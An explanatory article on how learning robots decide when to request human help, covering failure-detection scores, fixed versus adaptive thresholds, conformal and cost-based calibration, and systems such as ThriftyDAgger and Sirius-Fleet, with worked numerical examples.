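# Adaptive thresholds for robots' requests for human help

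## How a robot decides to ask for help, and why a fixed threshold stops fitting

An adaptive request threshold is a cut-off that determines when a learning robot asks a person for help, and it changes as the robot improves. While the robot works, software computes a warning score that should rise when failure is likely. When the score exceeds the threshold, the robot sends an intervention request for a person to watch or take over. Engineers can set the threshold once or revise it as task results and human corrections come in. Loosening the threshold makes the robot ask less often, and tightening it makes the robot ask more often.

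Companies already run robots with people on call. In his Robohub explainer *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), the Berkeley researcher Ryan Hoque writes that Waymo calls this practice "fleet response", Zoox calls it "TeleGuidance", and Amazon calls it "continual learning". He adds that these firms have had to rely on ad hoc solutions for deciding when a robot should give up control. The decision matters because human attention is scarce. One person cannot watch ten robots closely, but can look after ten that call only when they need help. Calling too often takes up too much of that person's time, while calling too rarely leads to dropped objects and collisions.

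### The deployment loop

A robot's behaviour comes from its policy, the learned rule that turns observations (camera images, joint positions) into actions. In most of the work described here the first policy comes from imitation. A person performs the task a few dozen times or more, and a standard learning algorithm fits a function to what the person did in each situation. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. Then the robot goes to work, and the following loop begins:

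1. The robot acts under its current policy, and a failure detector computes a warning score as it goes.
2. While the score stays below the request threshold, the robot carries on alone. When the score goes above it, the robot sends a request.
3. A person looks at the situation. They may leave the robot alone, or take control, steer it out of trouble and hand it back.
4. The system stores the run and marks which time steps the person controlled.
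5. At the end of the deployment round, engineers retrain the policy on the old and new data together. Usually they retrain the detector too. The next round starts with both.

The detector needs data to learn from, so people may have to supervise the entire first round, as they did in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

Step 3 distinguishes a request, which is a signal from the robot, from a takeover, which is a period when a person controls the robot, whether or not it asked. In the system that Liu and colleagues built, a request only tells the person to start monitoring, and the person then chooses whether to step in. Such a robot could make a hundred requests and receive thirty takeovers, or receive a takeover without any request if somebody happened to be watching. Other systems switch control as soon as the score crosses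 the threshold, so the two counts are the same. A claim that "interventions fell by half" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts requests or takeovers.

### Human-gated and robot-gated control

In a human-gated scheme, the person decides when to take over, while in a robot-gated scheme, the robot decides by comparing its score with a threshold. Human gating needs no threshold, but the person has to watch all the time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason human gating scales badly to many robots.

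Some systems still let a person decide when to intervene, where someone is already standing next to the robot. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a policy for folding clothes that a human operator corrects on a real robot. A binary variable is set to 1 while the operator has control and 0 otherwise, and only the stretches marked 1 supply new training data. As the policy improves, the operator steps in less often, even though the system has no request threshold to adjust. The developers treat the intervention rate as a sign of whether more correction data is worth collecting.

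*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, compares robot requests and human takeovers with a third method, in which the algorithm queries an expert for the right action. It describes each as a different trade-off between coverage, safety and expert effort. *BlenDAgger* (2026) drops the gate and blends the person's corrections with the policy's actions. Without a handover, there is no request threshold to set, so blended schemes mostly fall outside this subject.

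### From confidence thresholds to ensembles

The idea of a robot that asks for help when unsure predates deep learning. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014; journal version 2009), Chernova and Veloso taught a simulated car to weave through highway traffic. The car drove at a fixed speed and could stay in its lane, move left, or move right. A classifier picked the action and returned a confidence score. If confidence was too low, or if the situation was too far from anything in the training data, the simulation paused and the car asked the teacher what to do. The teacher could also correct a bad action afterward without being asked.

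Earlier systems of this kind used a single, hand-picked confidence threshold. Chernova and Veloso instead used a separate threshold for each decision boundary in the classifier. Their procedure sets some demonstrations aside and averages the classifier's confidence on the ones it gets wrong. The system asks for help when its confidence falls below that average. It recomputes the thresholds whenever it retrains the classifier, so an adaptive threshold of a sort existed in 2009.

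With the best single threshold the authors could find, the car needed 1,008 demonstrations before it stopped asking, and it still spent 3.8% of its test time in contact with other cars. With the adjustable thresholds it needed 504 demonstrations and the figure was 1.9%. One would expect a trade here, fewer questions for more crashes, but the fixed threshold was worse on both counts. A single number was too strict in regions the classifier had already mastered and too lax in regions where two actions were easy to confuse. (The only teacher was one of the authors, so the exact ratio shouldn't carry much weight.)

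Neither version eliminated the collisions, which disappeared only when the teacher could also correct the car without being asked. In the system that combined requests and corrections, 83% of the 703 demonstrations came from the car's own requests, mostly early in training, but teacher corrections made up 73% of the last hundred. By then the car was confident nearly everywhere and rarely asked for help, yet it still hit things occasionally. The mistakes that survive to the end of training are disproportionately the ones a confidence score does not flag. Requests were still useful during training. A version with only teacher corrections needed fewer demonstrations, 547, but had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the combined system.

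The retraining step comes from DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). DAgger has no mechanism for requesting help. It addresses the way small errors compound. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations an expert visits. Over a task of T steps, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average, because one error can carry it into situations that no demonstration covered, where it errs more. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. DAgger lets the learner act, has the expert label the states it reaches with the correct action, adds those labels to all the earlier data and retrains on the combined set. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes,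 the expected number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T rather than T².

The drawback is that an expert must label every state. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reduced this labelling with SafeDAgger, which they tested in a racing simulator with a rule-based program as the reference driver, standing in for a person. SafeDAgger adds a detector, a small network that uses the driving network's internal activations to predict whether its steering will differ from the reference driver's by more than a fixed amount. When the detector predicted a larger difference, the reference driver took over. Zhang and Cho chose the fixed amount so that about a fifth of the initial training examples counted as unsafe, and did not change it afterwards. At the start, the reference driver drove for 7.11% of test time on empty roads and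 10.81% in traffic. That share fell steadily over three rounds of retraining.

Two years later, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argued that a single limit on steering difference is too cautious in some places and too lax in others, because a small deviation from the expert is dangerous close to a wall but a large one is harmless in open space. They added a second test. They trained several copies of the policy and used the disagreement among them as a measure of the learner's doubt. The learner could act only if both its doubt and its distance from the expert's action were small. The doubt test relies on the assumption that experts keep away from danger, so that unfamiliar places tend to be the risky ones. That assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the expert has to pass close to danger to finish the task. EnsembleDAgger also requires the builder to choose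 two thresholds, and the authors acknowledged that they had no method for choosing them.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) went back to a human gate, in which the driver takes control when they see fit and keeps it until they hand it back. DAgger in its general form instead makes a weighted random choice at every time step between executing the expert's action and the learner's. A human driver's steering then takes effect only some of the time, which feels like lag and can make them overcorrect. HG-DAgger requires a person who can spot danger and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues rule the method out where people can't.

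Kelly and colleagues also derived a threshold from the takeovers. The system logged the policy's doubt at each takeover, and they averaged the last quarter of the log because late takeovers come from policies most like the finished one. To test the threshold, they started a simulated car in equally plausible states above and below it. The car had about 7.5 collisions per kilometre when it started above the threshold and about 0.6 when it started below, so the threshold separated risky states from safe ones, at least for that policy on that road. They used it only to assess the finished policy and left its use as a live trigger to future work.

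### A thousand episodes

A numerical example helps show what happens to a threshold as the robot's policy improves. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 episodes of a task and would fail in 200 of them without help. Its detector catches 90% of those failures, which produces 180 warranted requests. It also raises false alarms, requests made when the robot would have succeeded alone, in 10% of the 800 successes, which adds 80. The operator gets 260 requests in total. The other 20 failures are missed failures, in which the robot fails without asking for help.

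Suppose that after some retraining the robot fails only 50 times, and that with the same threshold the detector still catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes. Requests drop to 140 and missed failures to 5. But the robot now succeeds 950 times, so 95 of the 140 requests are false. The share of requests that waste the operator's time has risen from about three in ten in the first round to more than two in three. The detector's error rates haven't changed, but there are now fewer failures to catch and more successes that can trigger false alarms.

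An engineer who sees this may loosen the threshold. If the looser setting catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 3% of successes, requests fall to about 69 and missed failures rise to 10. The engineer could instead keep detection at 90% and, if the data allow it, retrain the detector until its false-alarm rate is 3%.

| Situation | Would fail alone | Failures caught | False alarms | Requests | Missed failures |
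|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 200 | 180 | 80 | 260 | 20 |
| Better policy, same threshold | 50 | 45 | 95 | 140 | 5 |
| Better policy, looser threshold | 50 | 40 | about 29 | about 69 | 10 |
| Better policy, better detector | 50 | 45 | about 29 | about 74 | 5 |

So requests can fall because the policy improved, because the detector improved, or because somebody loosened the threshold. Only loosening the threshold directly accepts more missed failures in exchange for fewer requests. An operator would barely notice the difference between the looser threshold, with 69 requests, and the better detector, with 74, but the looser threshold misses twice as many failures.

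Comparison with the first round hides the effect of loosening the threshold. Missed failures fell from 20 to 10 and requests from 260 to 69, but the whole reduction in missed failures came from the improved policy. The right comparison is the same policy with the old threshold, which would have missed 5 failures, so the looser threshold raised missed failures from 5 to 10.

Success rates can hide the same thing. The autonomous success rate, the share of tasks the robot completes with no human help available, is 80% in the first round and 95% afterwards, regardless of the threshold. The combined success rate, for robot and helper together, rises from 98% to 99.5% with the better policy, then falls to 99% with the looser threshold. These combined figures assume that the operator rescues every failure the detector catches, which is optimistic because a person who answers a request may only watch.

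In real systems, these causes usually occur together. In Zhang and Cho's simulator, the reference driver's share of the driving fell while the limit stayed fixed, so a looser limit did not cause the drop. But they retrained both the policy and the detector in every round, so the drop does not show how much each contributed.

### Why not leave the threshold alone?

The example held the detector's rates constant, which makes a fixed threshold look better than it is. In practice, the same threshold can mean something different after each retraining. For instance, doubt shrinks as the training data grows, so a fixed limit on doubt lets the policy act in more and more places, even though no one decided that it should.

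A fixed threshold can also make a robot ask for help too often. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, report that with a fixed uncertainty threshold the learner keeps requesting help even after it has learned to imitate the expert. In one of their driving simulations, the uncertainty score triggered a request on a curve that the human expert thought the trained car could handle. With a novice car, the same kind of score gave no warning when the vehicle in front swerved right. The score itself is at fault in these cases, because the first error calls for a higher threshold and the second for a lower one, and no single setting fixes both.

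A fixed threshold can also stop fitting when the robot's surroundings change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares a fixed alarm band with a monitor that keeps learning after deployment. Across simulated test suites, the fixed band raised false alarms on 8.2% to 23.2% of successful runs, while the learning monitor raised them on 8.2% to 8.9%. On the 950 successes in the example, the learning monitor would make about 80 unnecessary calls for help, while the fixed band could make as many as 220. But when several changes happened at once and failures became frequent, the learning monitor's false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%.

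*Reward-DAgger* (2026) lists, among the properties of a good trigger, that it should stay effective across rounds without repeated retraining or recalibration. Such a trigger would prevent the accidental loosening and save a good deal of work, but it would not remove the 95 false alarms, which appeared in the example even though the score's detection and false-alarm rates had not changed. Somebody still has to decide whether to accept them. In the example, loosening avoids about 71 requests but misses 5 more failures, or roughly 14 requests avoided per additional missed failure. That is probably a good trade for a robot that folds towels, but almost certainly not for one that drives a car.

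## Choosing a warning signal and setting the first threshold

Weighing 14 requests against one missed failure only makes sense if the warning score separates failing runs from successful ones. Changing the threshold trades false alarms against missed failures, but the score determines how good that trade-off can be. If failed and successful runs get similar scores, any threshold that catches most failures will also flag many successful runs.

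Most recent detectors monitor vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a detector of the same name, reports that VLAs succeed 80–90% of the time on tasks they were trained on and 30–60% of the time on new ones. Researchers usually report one of two figures for a detector. ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random failed run higher than a random successful one. Balanced accuracy is the average, at a particular threshold, of the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag. Random guessing gives 50% on both.

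### Signals that need no recorded failures

EnsembleDAgger measured uncertainty by training several copies of the policy and comparing their actions. Modern policies can have billions of parameters, so few teams have the compute to train several from scratch. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tunes one pretrained policy twice, on the same data in a different order. These policies turn random noise into an action in small steps, and the warning score is the sum of the squared differences between the two copies' steps.

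Across two simulated benchmarks and a real robot, this score averaged a balanced accuracy of 72%, eight percentage points above the best alternative. It raised no warning on 81% of successes, which, given the balanced accuracy, means it caught roughly 63% of failures. On the real robot, the second copy made each action take 1.53 times as long to compute. Four copies raised balanced accuracy there from 73% to 78% but took 2.48 times as long.

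Copies that learned from the same demonstrations can all make the same mistake, which keeps the score low while the robot fails. Differing answers can also be harmless, since a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side may sample very different plans. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) accounts for such harmless variation with a detector called FIPER. It samples a batch of plans and computes their entropy, which stays low when the plans fall into a few tight groups and rises when they scatter.

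FIPER also measures distance from familiar states. It trains a small network to imitate a frozen random network on observations from successful runs. The imitation is less accurate on unfamiliar observations, so the difference between the two networks' outputs measures novelty. Simpler versions store the policy's internal features from past data and measure how far the current features are from them.

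Robots often succeed in unfamiliar situations, so distance scores can raise many false alarms. In the simulations for *SAFE*, one standard distance measure had a ROC-AUC of 80% on familiar tasks and 67% on new ones. In the FIPER experiments, a detector based on clusters of familiar states raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs. The problem grows as a robot improves, because a better policy can handle more situations it has never seen, and the distance score still flags them. Distance also misses familiar steps that leave little room for error, such as putting a ring over a peg.

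FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds. In its most sensitive configuration, this rule caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When Römer and colleagues let either score raise the alarm at those settings, the detector caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs, which would save an operator almost no monitoring.

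A signal that takes less computation compares successive plans. Most current policies generate a short sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again, so each new plan overlaps with the unused end of the old one. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures the mismatch between the overlapping parts. It divides the mismatch by the speed of the motion, because a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work, and smooths the result heavily, because a robot can change its plan once for good reasons. It also uses a distance score and raises an alarm if either score is too high. Together, the two scores add only 1–2% to the time needed to compute an action.

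In VLA-FAIL, inconsistent plans show up when the robot makes fast, jerky movements, while the distance score does better when the robot keeps retrying the same action. Neither signal catches a robot that stops confidently halfway through the task, or one that ignores its instruction and smoothly does something else. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) covers part of this gap by having a vision-language model watch the run and monitor task progress separately. FIPER argues that such models react only once a mistake is visible, which may be soon enough for a stalled robot but is too late if a glass is already falling.

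### Signals that learn from failures

Another approach is to collect runs, label them as successes or failures, and train a network to predict the outcome. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, use a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned actions. A second network reads the sequence of predictions and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. Its balanced accuracy was 94% on tasks averaging 253 steps, 80% at 1,484 steps and 78% at 8,557 steps. (These figures are a little flattering, because the authors report the threshold setting that gave the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation.)

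Such a detector can become unreliable when the policy changes. Foresight had a ROC-AUC of 94% when it learned from runs of a VLA called π0.5 and then monitored a different policy, ACT. When it learned from ACT and monitored π0.5, it had 56%, which is close to guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recoveries explain the difference. After failing to pick up the first toy, π0.5 would sometimes take the second and go back for the first, whereas ACT failed. A detector that had only seen ACT could mistake the recovery for a failure. A robot that learns from human corrections is learning this sort of recovery, so keeping the old detector after retraining may produce false alarms on the behaviour the operator taught.

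*SAFE* takes its signal from the policy's internal features. It found that these features cluster in the same region in failing runs, even when the tasks differ, and trained a small network, called a probe, to recognise that region. On new simulated tasks, the probe's ROC-AUC was 78%, compared with 74% for both the best distance measure and the best check on successive plans. On familiar tasks, the probe and the distance measure both scored about 81%. The probe's advantage is therefore modest and appears mostly on new tasks.

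Probes can also raise the alarm too late. *SAFE* labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including those before anything went wrong and those after the object has fallen to the floor. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a probe called VLA-TuG using only the part of each failed run before the mistake. They count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the mistake.

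By that standard the results are disappointing. Across thresholds that gave false alarms on 0% to 40% of successes, the share of failures caught in time on a real robot averaged 48% for familiar tasks and 26% for new ones. A detector that flagged failures and successes equally often would average at most 20%. VLA-TuG was still the best method on new tasks in four of six settings.

Labels for failed runs are at least cheap now. Podolinsky and colleagues paid about one cent per failed run to have a commercial AI model label the videos. But the robot still has to fail, which is acceptable when it is handling a plastic bowl and much less so when it is near people. It also matters which policy produced the failures. *SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on the *SAFE* probe and tests it under changed conditions, keeps the policy frozen throughout, while a robot that learns on the job gets a new policy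 every round.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose a request costs 1 unit of the operator's effort and a missed failure costs 20, and suppose that help always prevents the failure. If the robot would fail with probability p, carrying on alone costs 20p on average and asking costs 1. The robot should therefore ask when p is above 1/20, or 5%. In general:

ask when p > t, where t = cost of a request / cost of a missed failure.

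If help works only some of the time, the rule should multiply the cost of a missed failure by the share of failures that help prevents. The rule also assumes the robot has to decide now. A robot that can check again in half a second may do better to wait for a clearer signal, if nothing can break in the meantime.

The rule does not use the robot's overall failure rate. If p is calibrated, meaning that 5% of the situations rated at 5% end in failure, the threshold can stay at 5% as the robot improves. The robot will ask for help less often because fewer situations will reach 5%.

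Most warning scores are not calibrated probabilities, though. The simplest *SAFE* probe adds a number between 0 and 1 at every step, so its score keeps growing for as long as the run lasts. With a score like that, the right threshold depends on how often the robot fails. Let π be the share of runs that would fail without help, and let L be the likelihood ratio of a score: how many times more common that score is among failed runs than among successful ones. Bayes' rule gives

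odds of failure = π / (1 − π) × L.

The condition p > t is the same as requiring the odds to exceed t / (1 − t), so the robot should ask when

L > t / (1 − t) × (1 − π) / π.

With t = 1/20, the first fraction is 1/19. When the robot fails in 20% of runs, (1 − π) / π is 4 and the optimal cut-off for L is 4/19, or about 0.21. When it fails in 5%, (1 − π) / π is 19 and the cut-off is 1, which is 4.75 times as high. The costs cancel out of that ratio, so it would be the same for a towel folder and a car, although their cut-offs would be very different.

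We can use the thousand episodes from the previous section to estimate how much this helps. We assume that the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a cut-off of L = 1 catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes.

| Failures without help | Cut-off for L | Requests | Missed failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.21 | 394 | about 6 | 512 |
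| 200 | 1 | 260 | 20 | 660 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 286 | about 1.5 | 316 |
| 50 | 1 | 140 | 5 | 240 |

At these costs, the original robot asked for help too rarely. It needed a threshold that produced 394 requests in the first round, not 260. That threshold is still correct after the robot improves, and loosening it would be a mistake because the looser setting in the earlier example would save 71 units in requests but add 100 in missed failures.

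A calibrated probability already includes the same adjustment, but only if someone keeps it calibrated. For example, a score with L = 1 gives no evidence for or against failure. A probability fitted in the first round would still put the chance of failure at 20% after the improvement, when the true figure is 5%. The estimate would be four times the real risk, so the robot would ask for help too often. Engineers who use probabilities don't have to move the threshold, but they do have to refit the probabilities, and changes in the robot's surroundings can make the fit inaccurate even when the policy stays the same.

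### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Many builders have no recorded failures and only a vague idea of costs. They can still limit false alarms with split conformal prediction, which needs only successful runs that were not used to train the detector.

1. Record n successful runs as a calibration set.
2. For each run, note the highest warning score it reached. A run triggers a request if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so this is the only number that matters.
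3. Sort the n numbers from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold.

To choose k, imagine adding one new successful run. If it comes from the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands above the k-th calibration run, and n + 1 − k of the places lie there. So the probability of a false alarm is at most (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1). To keep this below a chosen rate α, take

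k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 50 runs and α = 10%, k is 46, and the probability of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%. The derivation does not depend on the distribution of the scores or the quality of the policy.

The rounding matters with small samples. With 10 runs and α = 5%, the formula rounds to the eleventh number, but there are only ten, so no finite threshold meets the target and the robot could comply only by never asking for help. A 10% target needs at least 9 successful runs, a 5% target 19 and a 1% target 99. FIPER calibrated on 10 runs for each of its two real-robot tasks and averaged its results over ten targets from 1% to 10%. By this formula, 10 runs are enough for only the 10% target.

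Scores often rise and fall over a run in a regular way, so a constant threshold can be too strict at one stage and too loose at another. SAFE, FIPER and Foresight can use a threshold that varies with time. At each step, this threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin, which is wide enough that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − α. VLA-FAIL keeps a constant threshold because runs of the same task can differ a lot in length, so step 300 may fall at a different stage of the task in each run.

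A threshold can also be set separately for each time step, at the level that a share α of successful runs exceeds at that step. This doesn't guarantee that at most a share α of successful runs will raise a false alarm, because each run has many chances to cross a threshold. If the steps were independent, a 1% chance at each of 100 steps would produce a false alarm in 63% of successful runs.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. With α = 10%, a random number generator could satisfy it by triggering on about 10% of successes, but it would also catch only about 10% of failures. Römer and colleagues state this limit for FIPER. In their results, a constant conformal threshold raised false alarms on 13% of successes but caught only 59% of failures. The 91% detection rate quoted above came from separate thresholds for each time step, which lack the guarantee and raised false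 alarms on 35% of successes.

Even the false-alarm limit is weaker than it sounds. The constant threshold raised false alarms on 13% of successes, while the targets averaged 5.5%. Many of the test runs took place in deliberately altered scenes, and the derivation holds only for runs that resemble the calibration set. (The authors also used the same runs for training and calibration, and they acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate ones.)

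The false-alarm rate also depends on which runs the engineer happens to collect for calibration. The 9.8% above is an average over all possible sets of 50 runs. The threshold from any one set has a true false-alarm rate somewhat higher or lower than that, and only about 57% of sets meet the 10% target. Podolinsky and colleagues found that ordinary conformal thresholds met their targets in 57–71% of trials on familiar tasks. This is roughly in line with the method's guarantee, though they criticise it as a false sense of safety. On new tasks the share dropped to 21% at most, which is a real failure of the method.

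To limit missed failures, an engineer needs recordings of failed runs. The engineer applies the same ranking argument in reverse, sorting the highest scores from each failed run and setting the threshold low enough that few of them fall below it. This gives an upper bound on the threshold, while the limit on false alarms gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, no threshold satisfies both limits and the engineer has to improve the detector.

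VLA-TuG applies this idea with a statistical test that accepts a threshold only if it meets both limits with 90% confidence. The test found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 trials, depending on the target, which is useful to know before deployment. On familiar tasks, every accepted threshold met both limits. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of the trials with an accepted threshold. The drawback is that failures become scarcer as the robot improves. At a 5% failure rate, collecting 20 failures takes about 400 runs.

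With both error rates limited, Bayes' rule also gives a minimum for the share of requests that are warranted. If the detector catches at least a share β of failures and raises false alarms on at most a share α of successes, then

warranted share ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

With the detector from the thousand-episode example (β = 90%, α = 10%), the minimum falls from 69% to 32% as the robot improves. An operator told only that the system is "certified" would be surprised by a minimum as low as 32%.

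### Setting the threshold by budget

ThriftyDAgger, the algorithm by Hoque and colleagues, starts from the operator's time. The operator chooses a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot may request help, and the algorithm works out the thresholds. (This α limits requests of all kinds, whereas the α in conformal prediction limits false alarms.)

The algorithm computes two scores, and the robot asks for help if either is above its threshold. Novelty is the disagreement among five copies of the policy, measured as the variance of their proposed actions. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal from the current state, with a slight discount for more distant goals. A network learns Q from recorded runs, using a target of 1 at the goal and 0.9999 times its own estimate for the next state everywhere else. The algorithm uses both scores because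 novelty identifies places where the robot has nothing to imitate, while risk also catches familiar bottlenecks that a distance score misses.

Both thresholds are (1 − α) quantiles. With α = 1%, the algorithm takes the states the robot has visited under its own control, finds the novelty score that 1% of them exceed, and does the same for risk. It recomputes both thresholds after every episode. Because either score can trigger a request, the total can reach nearly twice the budget. In a simulated task with α = 1%, the robot handed over control at 1.15% of steps for novelty and 0.79% for risk.

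The rule for returning control to the robot is stricter. The robot resumes only when its risk is below the median for the states it has visited and its proposed action differs from the person's by less than the average gap on states the person has handled. So a robot that asks for help when its risk enters the top 1% must wait until its risk falls to the lower half before it continues alone. If both decisions used the same threshold, the robot could hand over control, recover slightly, take control back and ask again a moment later.

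The simulated task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for the human-gated HG-DAgger. Removing either the novelty score or the risk score lowered ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49, so both contribute. Part of its lead over HG-DAgger probably comes from the strict hand-back rule, which made takeovers longer and gave the policy about 56% more human actions to learn from. With a person available to answer requests, both policies succeeded in all 20 trials.

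This kind of budget is convenient during training, when every takeover supplies data and the operator has a fixed amount of time. It does not make the robot ask less as it improves, because 1% of the scores always lie above the 99th percentile. If retraining halved every risk score, the threshold would also halve and the robot would ask at the same states. The request rate is only roughly constant, because the pool includes states from earlier episodes, but the algorithm has no mechanism for lowering it.

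In the thousand-episode example, a budget applied to whole runs that produced 260 requests in the first round would produce 260 in the second round too. The improved robot would fail only 50 times without help, so at least 210 of those requests would be false alarms. The budget would catch more failures than the fixed threshold did, but nobody would have decided that catching them was worth that many false alarms. For a robot that never failed, the budget would still produce 260 requests. A conformal threshold with α = 10% would produce about 100, and a cost threshold on a calibrated probability would produce none.

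Someone therefore has to lower α. Hoque and colleagues suggest a higher value during training than at deployment, and a much lower one at night, when fewer operators are available. But the robot is no less likely to drop things at night. To choose α from the robot's performance instead, an engineer needs an up-to-date estimate of how often the robot would fail alone. The robot's requests make this hard to observe, because when a person steps in, no one sees how the run would have ended without help.

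## Recalibrating between deployment rounds

Sirius-Fleet, the multi-task system that Liu and colleagues presented in 2024, adjusts its thresholds after each deployment round using the intervention ratio, which is the share of time steps under human control. It uses this ratio as a stand-in for the robot's competence because the ratio is easy to log, while the robot's unaided failure rate may be hard to observe. The system loosens the threshold for tasks where people rarely had to take control and tightens it for tasks where they often did. Chernova and Veloso had earlier recomputed thresholds from a classifier's mistakes rather than from how much help the robot needed.

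Two earlier systems from the same laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin improved from round to round even without an adaptive threshold.

### Fewer takeovers without a threshold

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these, Sirius, which dates from 2022. It is human-gated, and the operator takes over with a hand controller. After each round, engineers retrain the policy on all the data so far, weighted so that human takeovers make up half of it. The 15 steps before each takeover get a weight of zero. They last about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time, so the robot was probably already making the mistake the operator was about to correct.

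The intervention ratio fell over three rounds on all four tasks, two simulated and two real. *ALOE* (2026), which trains a VLA under constant human supervision, also reports frequent takeovers in early rounds and fewer later. Since interventions can fall under constant supervision too, a falling ratio is weak evidence that an adaptive threshold works.

The ratio also depends on who is supervising, and so does any threshold computed from it. When 12 students supervised the same simulated nut-assembly task in Sirius, their intervention ratios ranged from 0.19 to 0.57. Some stepped in fewer than twice per run and others more than five times, and each student's average takeover lasted between 7 and 24 steps.

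The rule for ending a round also affects how often engineers recalibrate. A Sirius round ended when the new takeover data reached a third of the size of the original demonstrations, and *Reward-DAgger* collects a fixed number of corrections per round. With these rules, rounds get longer as the robot improves, so engineers would recalibrate less often. Sirius-Fleet instead runs 100 attempts per task per round. This keeps the schedule regular, but a robot that needs help in only 5 of the 100 attempts provides very few takeovers to learn from.

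Pruning stored runs the way Sirius does would produce a bad calibration set. In simulation, Liu and colleagues capped the stored data at 500 runs by discarding those with the fewest takeovers, and the policy did as well as with all the data or better. But this removes the smooth runs, so any percentile taken from the remaining data would describe the hard ones.

### A monitor with fixed thresholds

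Sirius needed constant attention. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, added a monitor so that a person had to look only when the robot asked. The monitor compresses the camera images and joint positions into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and a learned model of the robot's dynamics generates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. Two tests then run on these futures:

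- The novelty test measures how far the predicted embeddings are from the nearest embedding in the human demonstrations. If the average distance is above 0.06, the robot asks for help.
- The failure test averages a classifier's failure score over the futures and counts a state as failing if the average is above 0.6. The robot asks for help if 5 of the last 10 states count as failing, which filters out brief false alarms.

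The classifier learns from takeovers by treating the states just before them as failures, on the assumption that the person stepped in because they thought the robot was about to fail. This avoids the main drawback of the detectors in the previous section, which need recordings of real failures. The classifier has a third class for states under human control because people often take over in states that look like failures. Keeping the two apart improved its accuracy.

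These labels are rough. The students in the Sirius study stepped in 2.8 times in an average run of 186 steps. With Sirius's 15-step window, that would label up to 42 steps per run as failures, more than a fifth of the run, whether or not anything was wrong yet at the start of each window. Liu and colleagues also checked the monitor on runs that a person had watched throughout. Of the steps that either the monitor or the person marked as failing, both marked 21% to 32%, depending on the task. This overlap seems low, but useful early warnings also reduce it, and ThriftyDAgger scored only 4% to 20%.

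After each round, engineers retrained everything except the thresholds. The combined success rate still rose from the second round to the third on every task: from 98.5% to 100% for simulated nut assembly, from 93.2% to 98.7% for simulated threading, from 83.5% to 92.5% for packing coffee pods on a real robot and from 80.0% to 82.9% for real gear assembly. With a similar number of takeovers, ThriftyDAgger ended between 57.5% and 88.1%. (One person operated each task, so these results say little about other operators.)

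Fixed thresholds were evidently good enough for three rounds, but two features of the design would probably cause trouble over a longer period. Retraining changes the embeddings, so a distance of 0.06 in the third round may not be equivalent to the same distance in the first. The novelty test compares the robot's situation only with the original demonstrations, so it keeps flagging situations the robot has since learned to handle.

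### How Sirius-Fleet recalibrates

Sirius-Fleet addresses both problems. Its world model, which produces the embeddings and predicts future ones, learns from a large, varied dataset before deployment (50 tasks for the real robot). It then stays frozen, so a given camera image has the same embedding in every round. To measure novelty, the system groups the embeddings from all rounds into clusters and calculates the distance from a new embedding to the nearest cluster centre. The familiar region therefore grows as the robot gains experience.

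At the end of a round, the procedure for each task is as follows:

1. Compute the intervention ratio from the log of who controlled each step.
2. Fine-tune the failure classifier on the latest round, with the moments before each takeover labelled as failures.
3. Recompute the cluster centres from the data of all rounds so far.
4. Use the intervention ratio to choose a percentile, θ.
5. Measure the distance from each state in a validation set to its nearest centre, and take the θ-th percentile of these distances as the new novelty threshold.

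Engineers also fine-tune the policy on the accumulated data. In the next round, the robot asks someone to watch if either the classifier or the novelty test gives a warning.

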